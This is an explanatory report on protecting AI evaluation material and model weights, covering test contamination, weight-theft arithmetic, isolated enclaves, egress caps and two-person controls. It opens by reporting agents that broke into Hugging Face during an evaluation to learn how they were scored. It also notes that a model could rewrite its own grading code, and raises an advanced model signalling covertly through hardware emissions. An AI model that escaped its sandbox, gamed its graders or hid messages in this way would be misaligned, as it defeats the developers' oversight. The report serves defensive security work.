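Models sometimes look for information about scoring during the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

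A developer has to keep the grading code and reference answers away from the model it is testing, as well as from outsiders. A model that could edit the grading code could give itself any score.

### Held-out questions and canary strings

The simplest defence against contamination is a held-out set of questions that the developer neither publishes nor trains on. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but a private test set, and its published examples aren't in the live test. *M-GATE* points out that people can sometimes detect contamination but can't undo it.

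A held-out set can also expose memorization. If the public and private questions are equally hard, a model that scores much better on the public ones has probably seen them. The comparison needs a lot of questions, however. For a model that answers a proportion p of questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between two sets of n questions is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's accuracy is 70% and each set has 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 6.5 percentage points, so a gap of up to 13 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions in each set, the 13 points drops to 4. Expert questions about dangerous biology are expensive to write, so a developer may have only a few hundred.

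Using a held-out set can also spoil it. Testing a rival's model through its public service sends the questions to the rival's computers, where they become inference data. The rival may store them and train on them unless a contract forbids it.

Canary strings are meant to protect tests that people can download. The makers of a test put a long random string in every file, and developers who cooperate exclude any document containing it from their training data. Anyone can later ask a model to complete the string. A model that does so correctly must have seen it, most likely in a file from the test but possibly in an article about the test.

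According to the blog post *reasons to care about canary strings*, researchers introduced canary strings in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large benchmark. Several frontier models have since reproduced that benchmark's string, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPQA also had a canary string in its files and came with a request not to post the questions online, but ERNIE still reproduced a third of the questions.

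Google chooses to search its training data for the text of known benchmark questions rather than filter by canary string. In a discussion of the post, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method, because people often copy a question without the string. The post's author thinks it is weaker. Each method catches documents that the other misses, and the commenter and the author would both prefer to use the two together. However, a developer can only search for questions it has a copy of, and it won't have the questions from a safety test that someone else owns and keeps secret. If such a test leaks, a canary string may be the only protection.

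Harmless held-out test questions don't need the top tier. If one leaks, the developer has to write another, and nobody outside the company is less safe until someone relies on the spoiled test. A confidential label is usually enough, as long as the training teams can't open the files.

### Records of how the safeguards fail

The case for top-tier classification is strongest for attack prompts. Anyone who can type can use a prompt that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards, without stealing the model or renting expensive hardware.

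Detailed results can be almost as useful to an attacker as the attack prompts themselves. If a report showed that a classifier blocks 99% of weapons requests in English but only 70% in another language, an attacker who saw it would know which language to use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who work closely with a model's safety classifiers can learn ways to get around them, which would help an adversary if those methods leaked.

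Yet one study puts evaluation material near the bottom of its risk ratings. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on 39 experts to rate how far different kinds of access to a closed model could help someone attack it. The study is from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and Google supported it. It rated access to evaluation data and results like this:

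| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Accidental exposure of sensitive findings | High |
| Getting past the safeguards | Medium |
| Reconstructing the model's abilities | Medium |
| Stolen login credentials | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | Low |
| Using the model to cause harm | Low |

Overall, evaluation material and the ability to send prompts to a model were rated the least risky kinds of access. The high rating for accidents fits how people copy results into slides, emails and draft reports.

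These ratings are a good reason not to treat a whole evaluation like a weight file, but they can't determine the tier of each part. Hurel and colleagues put harmless benchmark scores and working attack methods in one category. And because they rated threats to the developer's model, their ratings hardly reflect the danger of a reference answer that would help someone make a pathogen without any model.

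Most records of failures should eventually move to a lower tier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Security researchers often set a deadline when they report software flaws because it puts pressure on the developer to fix them. But if there is still no fix after a year, releasing the prompt that causes the failure puts the public at risk because of the developer's delay. The developer also has to test the fix on every model still in use, because a prompt that no longer works on the newest model may still work on an older one.

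### Tests that governments keep secret

The US government keeps some tests secret under its own classification rules. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

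The order lets the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It doesn't guarantee them access to the questions or specify the process's classification level. A developer could therefore learn that its model is over the threshold without being able to check whether a faulty question caused that result.

Semafor reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating cyber risks, but didn't plan to publish the details. Critics objected that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret. The article's author replied that the science is too young for any test to certify a model as safe, and that the tests are mainly meant to give the government a head start on new abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair defence of secrecy for intelligence work, but tests with that purpose are weaker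 as public evidence, and companies shouldn't cite them to show customers that a model is safe.

Nuclear weapons are a special case because the US government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as restricting weapons design information from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, writes it down. A company would therefore be taking a serious legal risk if it hired physicists to write a realistic test and kept the answers on its own servers. Anthropic has instead had the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US warheads, test its models for nuclear risks, and it doesn't publish the results. Only the government can decide who may read the questions, so the company's own tiers don't matter here.

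### What outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes in a test. When researchers rechecked part of MMLU in 2024, they found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined. They could do this because the questions were public. A secret virology test might have just as many errors. If a reference answer is wrong, the grading code marks a correct and dangerous answer as a failure, and the developer could conclude that the model is safer than it is.

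Companies also have an interest in the outcome. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. That case supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. Volkswagen knew the official test well enough to program its cars to recognise it, so a secret test would have been harder to cheat. But outside researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, which required access to the cars.

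According to McCaslin and colleagues, the reports that developers publish with new models often leave out basic facts about how they ran their tests. For its report on the o3 model, for example, OpenAI used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a public test about laboratory protocols. It replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't compare the score with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed.

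Wider access can also make up for rushed work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release, and argues that more reviewers would find more ways to improve the tests. Charnock and colleagues add that it is harder for a developer to report only its best runs when outsiders can repeat the tests.

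Putting all safety evaluation material in the top tier would also mean giving top-tier access to the biologists who write the questions and the analysts who read the transcripts, most of whom never use the weights directly.

### Publishing part of an evaluation

A developer can answer many of these objections without publishing its questions. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the uncertainty in the score and how human experts did on the same test. But they ask for only one example question with a response. If even that is too sensitive, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in its report.

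This lets readers judge the design of a test, but they can't check its answers. A test with an excellent method may still have wrong answers to 40 of its 200 questions. The independent body should therefore check the answers to a random sample of questions itself, and its statement should give the number of errors it found.

The Frontier Model Forum has published the most detailed scheme for dividing an evaluation into tiers, although it covers only biology. The third tier is the most restricted.

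| Tier | Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General method, safe examples, headline findings, full results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Detailed methods, full descriptions of the threats, detailed analysis |
| 3 | Those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, private test sets, training data used to improve the model's score |

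The scheme is preliminary, and its experts disagreed on parts of it. Many wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to get a model's best performance in a test, because a low score means little unless readers know which techniques were used. The Forum put these techniques in the second tier because the experts did not reach a consensus.

Some of the experts also thought that a developer should reveal more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because the developer is asking the public to accept a risk, and details of a test that the model failed are less likely to help an attacker. But if companies publish details after reassuring results and withhold them after alarming ones, an attacker can learn something from their absence.

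Developers could make secret tests more credible by publishing a cryptographic checksum before testing, computed from the test file combined with a long random number. An auditor who later receives the file and the number can confirm that nobody dropped embarrassing questions after seeing the scores. The random number stops outsiders from using the checksum to test guesses about the file's contents. The checksum doesn't show that the questions were good, so the developer would still need the independent marking.

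When a test is no longer useful, the developer can publish its harmless questions and lose very little. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in old results.

### How far published standards go

The published standards let developers choose the tier for safety evaluation material, as they do for model weights. The Frontier Model Forum's third tier comes closest to assigning one, because it covers private test sets and model weaknesses. But the Forum's guidelines are voluntary advice about whom to tell, and they don't specify how a company must store the files or which of its staff may open them.

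NIST lists test data and model weights together in its plans for overlays, without ranking them. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't name evaluation material in its list of critical assets, but the list does include software and model inputs, which could cover grading code and attack prompts.

Developers often report results from private tests, so they do hold some questions back, but the reports don't show whether those questions are kept in the same tier as the weights or in an ordinary shared folder. The case for putting particular evaluation material in the top tier therefore rests on inference from the harm it could do. Only the government's classified tests have a legal basis for their secrecy.

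### Tiers for Fernhill's evaluations

Fernhill gives each part of an evaluation its own tier, and records the reason and the event that would lower it (the scheme is only an illustration):

| Part | Tier | Main reason | When the tier can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method, headline results and safe sample questions | Public | Outsiders need them to judge the claim | Already public |
| Harmless held-out questions and their answers | Confidential | A leak would spoil the test | When Fernhill retires the test |
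| Hazardous questions, answers and marking guides | Restricted | They could teach someone to cause harm | Only if specialists agree that the hazard has passed |
| Attack prompts that still work | Restricted | Anyone could use them immediately | After a fix works on every model in use |
| Grading code | Confidential, change-controlled | A model or an employee could exploit or alter it | When Fernhill retires the test |
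| Raw transcripts of dangerous-ability tests | Restricted | They may contain hazardous answers | After a reviewer clears them |
| Detailed results on safeguards | Restricted, change-controlled | They show where to attack | After Fernhill fixes the weaknesses |

The evaluation team objected to the rule on transcripts. The team reads them to find out when the grading code has marked a good answer wrong, or when the model has failed only because a tool crashed. If only three people could read them, nobody would notice many of these mistakes, and Fernhill might release a dangerous model because its score was wrong. The security team replied that one helpful-only transcript could contain better instructions than anything in the test.

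Fernhill kept the tier but changed who has access. All eleven people on the evaluation team can read the transcripts on a protected system that holds no weights, and they can't copy them elsewhere. The team can also lower a batch to confidential when a biologist has read a sample and the questions were only about ordinary laboratory work.

A second argument was about 300 virology questions that a contractor had written from published papers. The security team wanted them restricted because of the subject, while the contractor wanted to publish them all so other companies could use them. Two outside virologists found 12 hazardous questions, all of which combined details from several papers. Fernhill restricted those 12 and published 100 of the others with a canary string. It kept the remaining 188 confidential as a held-out set, and will replace them if a new model does much better on the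 published questions than on the confidential ones.

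## Separating the top tier: networks, enclaves and limits on outgoing data

Developers separate their top-tier material from everything else they run, because a "restricted" label on a weight file doesn't stop a hacker who already controls the server that holds it. Engineers call this separation segmentation. A developer first reduces the number of copies of the file, then cuts off access from every machine that doesn't need it, such as the payroll server and most researchers' laptops. Finally, it surrounds the few remaining machines with a boundary that still works after an attacker gets inside.

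The boundary is the hardest part to build, and it matters most against skilled attackers. RAND's list of controls for weights begins with encrypting the file and restricting access to authorized people and roles. An attacker who steals the right administrator's login may defeat both, but a cable that can carry only a million bits a second still limits how fast they can send data out.

### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

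Thiergart and colleagues describe such a boundary in detail in version 0.1 of their voluntary SL5 standard. It protects "covered models", which the developer itself designates once they pass its capability thresholds.

The outer layer is an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff use it to develop, train and run models for the company's own purposes. It can link several sites, including a city office, as long as traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, which must come from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

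Inside this network are the weight enclaves, which contain only the systems that need direct access to the weights: those that train, fine-tune or run a covered model, or study its internal workings. Four rules set an enclave apart:

- It occupies a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves but can't connect them directly by network.
- It runs only approved software, which staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can program interactively, typing a command and seeing the result at once.
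- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Any transfer too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive.

Thiergart and colleagues also call the enclaves air-gapped, but they use the term loosely, because each enclave has a narrow connection to the surrounding network through which staff can send in code and prompts and get answers.

Many experiments don't need the weights and can run outside the enclaves, including those that run research code written by a covered model. No human has fully reviewed this code, so it runs in confined environments with few privileges. The draft mainly considers a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and whose best models are valuable because of their use inside the company.

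That assumption limits who can use the design. The air-gapped network must not contain anything the public can reach, so a developer could not sell online access to a covered model running there. A company that relies on income from a public service can adopt the enclaves but not the whole design.

### Rooms and racks

Computers give off faint radio signals, and a skilled spy with an antenna nearby can sometimes use them to work out what a machine is processing. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. Every machine with a network path to protected material sits in a "Red Zone" with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, radio shielding and its own conditioned power supply. Windows, wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, and nobody may be in the zone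 alone.

Racks that process covered models get a second layer of shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Besides the threat from spies, Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced model could vary its own hardware's emissions to send a hidden message.

They haven't decided whether developers need the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also let a company's own security chief certify the facility, and ask whether such a certificate would mean much. It would be weak evidence for outsiders, because the signer works for the company that wants to start using the facility.

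### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

Most secrets are small, but weights are not. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early detailed case for using their size against a thief. An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected zone in a given time. If a file has S bytes and the link carries r bits a second, the thief needs at least

t = 8S / r seconds

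A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte. Copying it out would take about 13 minutes over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second, but 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

Answers have to leave through the same link that a thief would use to take the weights, so a limit on outgoing data has to allow for that traffic. A service that sends a million tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, needs 32 megabits a second, and at that rate the weights could leave in about three days. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a limit on outgoing data alone would delay a thief by about a day.

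A commenter on that post pointed out that a thief who used the whole link would block every customer's answers, and someone would surely notice. In practice, the thief has to use spare capacity or hide data inside real answers. But noticing a theft doesn't help if it finishes before the security team can react, so the cap has to be low enough for the team to find the intruder and cut the link before the theft is complete.

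A cap on speed is also not enough against a patient thief. A link capped at 1 megabit a second can still carry almost 4 terabytes in a year, and RAND has warned that advanced intrusions can last for years. The developer therefore also has to count the total data sent and explain where it went. Thiergart and colleagues ask for this kind of accounting, along with monitoring for hidden messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests a rule that helps: no message may leave the server unless it matches a request that came in.

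At least one developer already uses egress limits. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described its limits in May 2025 as preliminary. They were among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would probably be caught before finishing. As a side benefit, setting the limits forced the company to learn where its outgoing data was going.

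Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to set its own cap, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Their method assumes that a covered model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, as may well be the case for a public service with heavy traffic, they require other controls.

### Thieves and defenders can both compress

A thief can compress a model's weights further than a company normally would, because the thief can spend time repairing the copy afterwards. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* and reported that attackers could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss.

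Those ratios start from 16 bits per weight, so they are half as large for a file that already uses 8. The tests also used small models. One with 1.5 billion weights, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained, scored 54.9% on the MMLU knowledge test, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although it had far less retraining. The evidence that larger models compress better is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on tests of what the models could do. One bit per weight is a cautious assumption for planning a cap.

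The developer can compress its answers in return. In Redwood Research's scheme, the strong model runs in an inner data centre, while identical copies of a weaker model, which the developer can afford to lose, run both there and in an outer one. The strong model writes an answer, and the weak model predicts each token of it. Only the information needed to correct those predictions crosses the boundary, and the outer copy uses it to rebuild the text. If the weak model gave the right token a probability p, the token costs about

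−log₂ p bits

A token that the weak model thought 50% likely costs one bit, and one that it was nearly sure of costs almost nothing.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tried this on real chatbot conversations. A general model compressed the text to 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular subjects compressed it to about 9%. The table assumes 10%, which cuts the illustrative service's data rate from 32 to 3.2 megabits a second.

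| Speed of the link | 1 TB file (8 bits per weight) | 125 GB copy (1 bit per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 32 Mbit/s (answers uncompressed) | 2.9 days | 8.7 hours |
| 3.2 Mbit/s (answers compressed) | 29 days | 3.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 12 days |

If the developer compresses its answers and the thief compresses the stolen file, the delay is about three and a half days, roughly what it would be if neither did. A developer that compresses its answers but assumes the thief will steal a full-sized file would overestimate the delay by a factor of eight.

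Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much tighter limit. A small model attempts a problem and then asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the protected zone. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. The method isn't reliable enough for a commercial service yet, but it could eventually let developers keep their most capable models behind the strictest limits while weaker models write out the answers for users.

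Generated images can carry much more stolen data than text. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user receives 240,000 bits of text a day, while a single generated image contains 12 million bits, or 50 times as much. They imagine a thief who controls 200,000 accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. They estimate that stealing a model the size of GPT-4, compressed by a factor of 32, would take about six months through text alone, but less than four days if each account also received one image a day. A developer can avoid much of this risk by running its image generator outside the enclave and sending it only a text description.

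Other defences look less promising. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where a copy came from and when. The mark survived ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it, and it can help only after a theft.

In 2024, a Redwood Research writer who is not a security specialist estimated a chance of about 25% that upload limits could cheaply guarantee the safety of weights against remote attackers, and about 60% that they would be a useful line of defence. Later work on compression supports the view that limits are more likely to be useful than to guarantee safety. A cap slows the theft of weights, but this helps only if a team uses the extra time to respond.

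### Material too small for a cap

An egress limit barely protects the rest of the top tier. At 1 megabit a second, a 200-megabyte adapter can be copied out in 27 minutes, a 1-megabyte file of working attack prompts in eight seconds, and the 32-byte key to the weights in a fraction of a millisecond.

Hazardous test answers and attack prompts therefore need a different kind of separation than weights do. Staff who work with this material mostly read and edit text, so the developer can keep it on a small system with no outgoing connection and have them work there. Putting it in the weight enclave would only give more people access to the enclave.

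A cap also can't stop an intruder who has taken over the servers from running the model there without the usual safeguards and sending out only the answers they want. That does less damage than a stolen copy, since the developer can end it by shutting the intruder out.

### Encryption while a model is running

Encryption at rest protects stored files, so the data on a stolen disk can't be read without the key. Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines. Neither protects data in use, because ordinary processors have to decrypt weights before they can calculate with them. While the weights are decrypted, anyone who controls the machine may be able to read them from memory.

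Confidential computing tries to close this gap with a protected part of the processor that even the machine's administrator can't read. The processor also has to convince the owner of the weights that it is genuine, a step called attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip.
2. As the machine starts, the chip records a checksum of its firmware and software.
3. The chip signs those checksums with a protected key.
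4. The owner's system checks the signature and compares the checksums with an approved list.
5. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Attestation proves that a particular kind of chip started up with particular code, but not that the code is safe. An approved program with a bug that copies weights into its answers will still pass every time.

The chips that run large models, called accelerators, also fall short of what Thiergart and colleagues want. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, so an attacker who breaks into that processor may get past both. The draft proposes that the accelerator itself block access, regardless of commands from the rest of the server. Manufacturers' security promises also exclude physical attacks, which a spy agency with an insider in the building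 could attempt.

More subtly, an attacker might leak part of the model by chaining together permitted operations, such as one that copies a block of numbers and another that sends results out. Firmware could allow operations to run only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, programmers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that none can leak data, alone or in combination. The second approach doesn't depend on the chip makers but makes the software harder to write. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either approach will work for ordinary training and research.

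Chip makers need years to add security features and must do so before a design is final. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model will have to protect it with whatever chips it can buy.

### Locking weights to approved hardware

The tamper-proof secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues list as a priority would go further. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in devices that use a key without revealing it. Doing the same for weights is much harder, because the device would have to protect terabytes of data and feed it to very fast processors.

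A more modest tool is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose weights have to run on a customer's hardware. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published it in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine passes attestation under conditions the developer has signed. Each request includes a fresh random challenge, so nobody can reuse an old proof. A separate program, the key broker, checks the proof and encrypts the decryption key so that only that running workload can open it. The developer can later withdraw access.

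The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of this on real hardware. The 91 published tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the cryptographic checks on graphics chips. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is encouraging, but it is the vendor's own claim, and a developer would still have to test the exact machines it plans to use.

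A more basic weakness, Pogorelec points out, is that an attacker who extracts the secret key from a genuine chip can sign false proofs that look valid. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and the standard can't detect a key stolen that way. The Weight Custody Manifest therefore suits a customer the developer mostly trusts, but not one that might take the machine apart.

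### A target that developers could reach sooner

Much of the SL5 draft would take years to carry out. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposed that the US government pay first for small pilot sites, which would run finished models but not train them, and then for full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

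RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) focuses instead on organized crime and insiders. It adapts 262 controls from NIST's SP 800-53 to address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND intends developers to be able to adopt the controls step by step within six to 12 months. Like the SL5 draft, the set is a nonbinding proposal.

| | RAND's SL3 set | SL5 draft, version 0.1 |
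|---|---|---|
| Main attackers | Organized crime, insiders | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Controls | 262 | About 40, only those that take years to prepare |
| Time needed | Six to 12 months | Ready for use by 2028 or 2029 |
| New buildings and chips | The timetable leaves little room for them | Central to the design |

The SL5 draft has fewer controls because it is incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add most of the controls in existing high-security government baselines, so the finished standard will be much longer.

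For most developers, SL3 is the better place to start. In RAND's 2024 study, crime groups and insiders already had many feasible routes to the weights, and a shielded building would block few of them. But a developer that expects to need SL5 needs to start the slow parts before it finishes SL3. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

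### What isolation costs

The first drawback for researchers is slower work. Someone studying a model's internal workings usually looks at one result before choosing the next question, and in a weight enclave each new program has to wait for testing and a signature. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by allowing quick, unreviewed experiments in the outer network, but this doesn't help people whose work requires the weights.

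A limit on outgoing data may make training across several sites impossible. During training, groups of processors regularly combine their gradients, which are the corrections they calculate for every weight. For a trillion weights at 16 bits each, one set of gradients is 2 terabytes and would take 185 days to send at 1 megabit a second. A courier who took eight hours to carry it on a drive would average over 500 megabits a second, but could deliver only a few sets a day. A training run that takes a step every 20 seconds has more than 4,000 steps a day.

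Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some trial-and-error training could work with one exchange a day. They list the problem as an open question and invite better ideas. Drives also bypass the egress limit, since one drive can hold the whole model. The model's security then depends on the encryption and on the people who carry the drive.

Isolation can also make a service less reliable. With two encryption devices in a row, the link stops if either fails, and the draft doesn't yet specify how to provide a backup. Nevo responds to such drawbacks by proposing to develop the tools now without necessarily using them, so that a company or government can raise its defences quickly if a model needs them. This is sensible for buildings and chips but works less well for habits, because a research team that has never worked under these rules will be slow when they suddenly apply.

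### Fernhill's enclave

Fernhill sells public access to its main model, so it can't adopt the full SL5 design. It puts the trillion-weight model in an enclave with one limited link to the customer-facing servers (the figures here are illustrative). The service sends 200,000 tokens a second, which compression reduces to an average of 0.64 megabits a second. Fernhill caps the link at 0.8 megabits a second to allow for busy periods.

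A thief who took over the whole link would need 14 days to copy out the weights, compressed to one bit each, and customers would start complaining within minutes. A thief who used only the average spare capacity would need 72 days. Fernhill also compares each day's outgoing data with the answers it has sent, and cuts the link if more than half a gigabyte is unexplained. Stealing the weights without crossing that threshold would take 250 days. Data hidden inside real answers would not show up in this count, so Fernhill checks samples of answers separately.

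The eight researchers who study the model's internal workings objected to the enclave. They wanted to record the model's internal activity as it read a million tokens, which would produce about 20 gigabytes for a single layer. Sending that out would fill the link for more than two days. They agreed to analyze the recordings inside the enclave and take out only the results, but they objected to waiting a day for a signature every time they changed a line of code.

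The security team offered the researchers a signed toolkit of standard measurements that they could run in any order. It then realized that someone could reconstruct part of the model from enough small measurements. Fernhill now limits each researcher to 50 megabytes of results a week, so all eight could remove about 21 gigabytes in a year, a sixth of the size of the smallest copy it considers usable. For a measurement that isn't in the toolkit, the researchers write and test the code on an open model outside the enclave, then wait for the signature.

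## Requiring two people: dual authorization, split keys and staff vetting

Some employees have to be able to copy, move and delete model weights, and a weight enclave does little to stop one of them from stealing the weights. A hacker who steals an employee's login gets the same powers. Developers therefore try to set up dangerous operations so that no one person or stolen account can carry them out alone.

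### What each rule requires

Dual authorization means an operation runs only after two authorized people approve it. If Fernhill applies the rule to deleting backups, an administrator's delete command only creates a request for approval.

Two-person integrity means that nobody may be alone with protected material or equipment. For example, the draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans being alone in a Red Zone. A door that takes two people to open doesn't achieve this, because one of them could then walk away. Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026) specifies this kind of entry control for highly sensitive areas, with two people using separate cards, keys or PINs.

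Split knowledge divides a secret, such as a key, so that no single person holds enough to use it. It can work even if an attacker takes over the approval software, provided the whole key isn't stored there.

Separation of duties assigns the steps of a process to different people. For example, one engineer writes a program for the enclave, another signs it, and neither can edit the log. Each step still needs only one person, so if the signer doesn't read the code, the writer can put anything in it.

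Two-person rules also differ in whether the person requesting access counts as one of the two. Under the design in Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), nobody has standing access to critical systems, and an employee who needs it asks a coworker for temporary access and gives a business reason. The requester counts as one of the two people, so a dishonest requester has to fool only one colleague. NIST's wording calls for two authorized people to approve, so the operation takes three people if the requester can't be one of them.

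### One export request

Suppose Fernhill needs a copy of its main model at a second data centre. At the enclave's cap of 0.8 megabits a second, the 1-terabyte file would take about 116 days to send, so it has to travel on an encrypted drive.

1. An engineer submits a request that gives the file's checksum, the destination, the drive's serial number, the reason and a deadline.
2. The approval software checks that the engineer's job allows such a request and that the destination is on an approved list.
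3. The head of the team that runs the model confirms that the second site needs the copy, and signs the request with a hardware key.
4. The software picks one of ten weight custodians at random. The custodian, who has a different manager, checks the encryption and the travel arrangements, then signs too.
5. The software verifies both signatures and issues a permission that works once, for that file and that drive, within two hours.
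6. An approved program encrypts the weights and copies them, so nobody needs to type commands in the enclave. Two people stay with the drive until it arrives.
7. The program records the request, the signatures, the time and the result in a log on a separate system.
8. Staff at the second site confirm the checksum. If they haven't done so by the deadline, the security team investigates.

Each signature covers the whole request. Otherwise the engineer could get approval to export a small test file and then substitute the weights.

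The random choice in step 4 makes an accomplice less useful. If the engineer has bribed one custodian out of ten, the software will pick that custodian only 10% of the time. The engineer could withdraw the request and try again until the software picked the bribed custodian, so Fernhill sends a resubmitted request to the same custodian as before.

The log needs its own two-person rule. *Dual Authorization*, the security company Tenable's copy of an optional NIST control, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Fernhill also applies dual authorization to its approval software and the list of custodians. Otherwise an administrator could add a fake custodian or turn off the check, then export the weights without a second person's approval.

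### Splitting a key

Fernhill sends the drive without its key. It could split the key among several people using threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The owner makes n shares and chooses a threshold k. Any k shares rebuild the key, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. If Fernhill instead cut the key in half and gave each half to a different person, each would know half of it, and losing either half would make the drive unreadable.

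A small example needs any two of three shares. Let the secret be 7. The computer picks a random number, here 5, and uses both to define a line, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13:

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 13)

The three custodians get f(1) = 12, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9. Two points determine a line, and the secret is the line's value at zero. The first two custodians can calculate it as 2 × 12 − 4 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13. The first custodian alone knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. Exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 12, so the share doesn't make any of them more likely. A real key uses a far larger prime number than 13, and a higher threshold uses a curve instead of a line.

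The choice of k and n balances protection against theft with protection against loss. A two-of-three scheme withstands one dishonest holder and one lost share, while a three-of-five scheme withstands two of each. A five-of-five scheme would withstand four dishonest holders, but one lost share would make the key unrecoverable. Fernhill uses three-of-five because it rated both the key's confidentiality and its availability high.

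When the custodians combine their shares, the machine they use briefly holds the whole key, and an attacker who controls that machine can copy it. Combining the shares inside a tamper-resistant device reduces this risk. In some newer schemes, each custodian's device does part of the decryption, and the whole key never exists in one place.

Split keys suit drives and backups better than live servers, because three custodians would have to gather every time a server restarted. Thiergart and colleagues let developers enforce dual authorization with either split knowledge or an approval workflow.

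### How much a second person helps

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of turning thief, and that one person's choice has no effect on another's. (The 0.1% is only an illustration.) For n people who each have a chance p,

P(at least one thief) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(at least two thieves) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| | 200 people with access | 10 people with access |
|---|---|---|
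| At least one thief in a year | 18% | 1% |
| At least two thieves in a year | 1.7% | 0.0045% |

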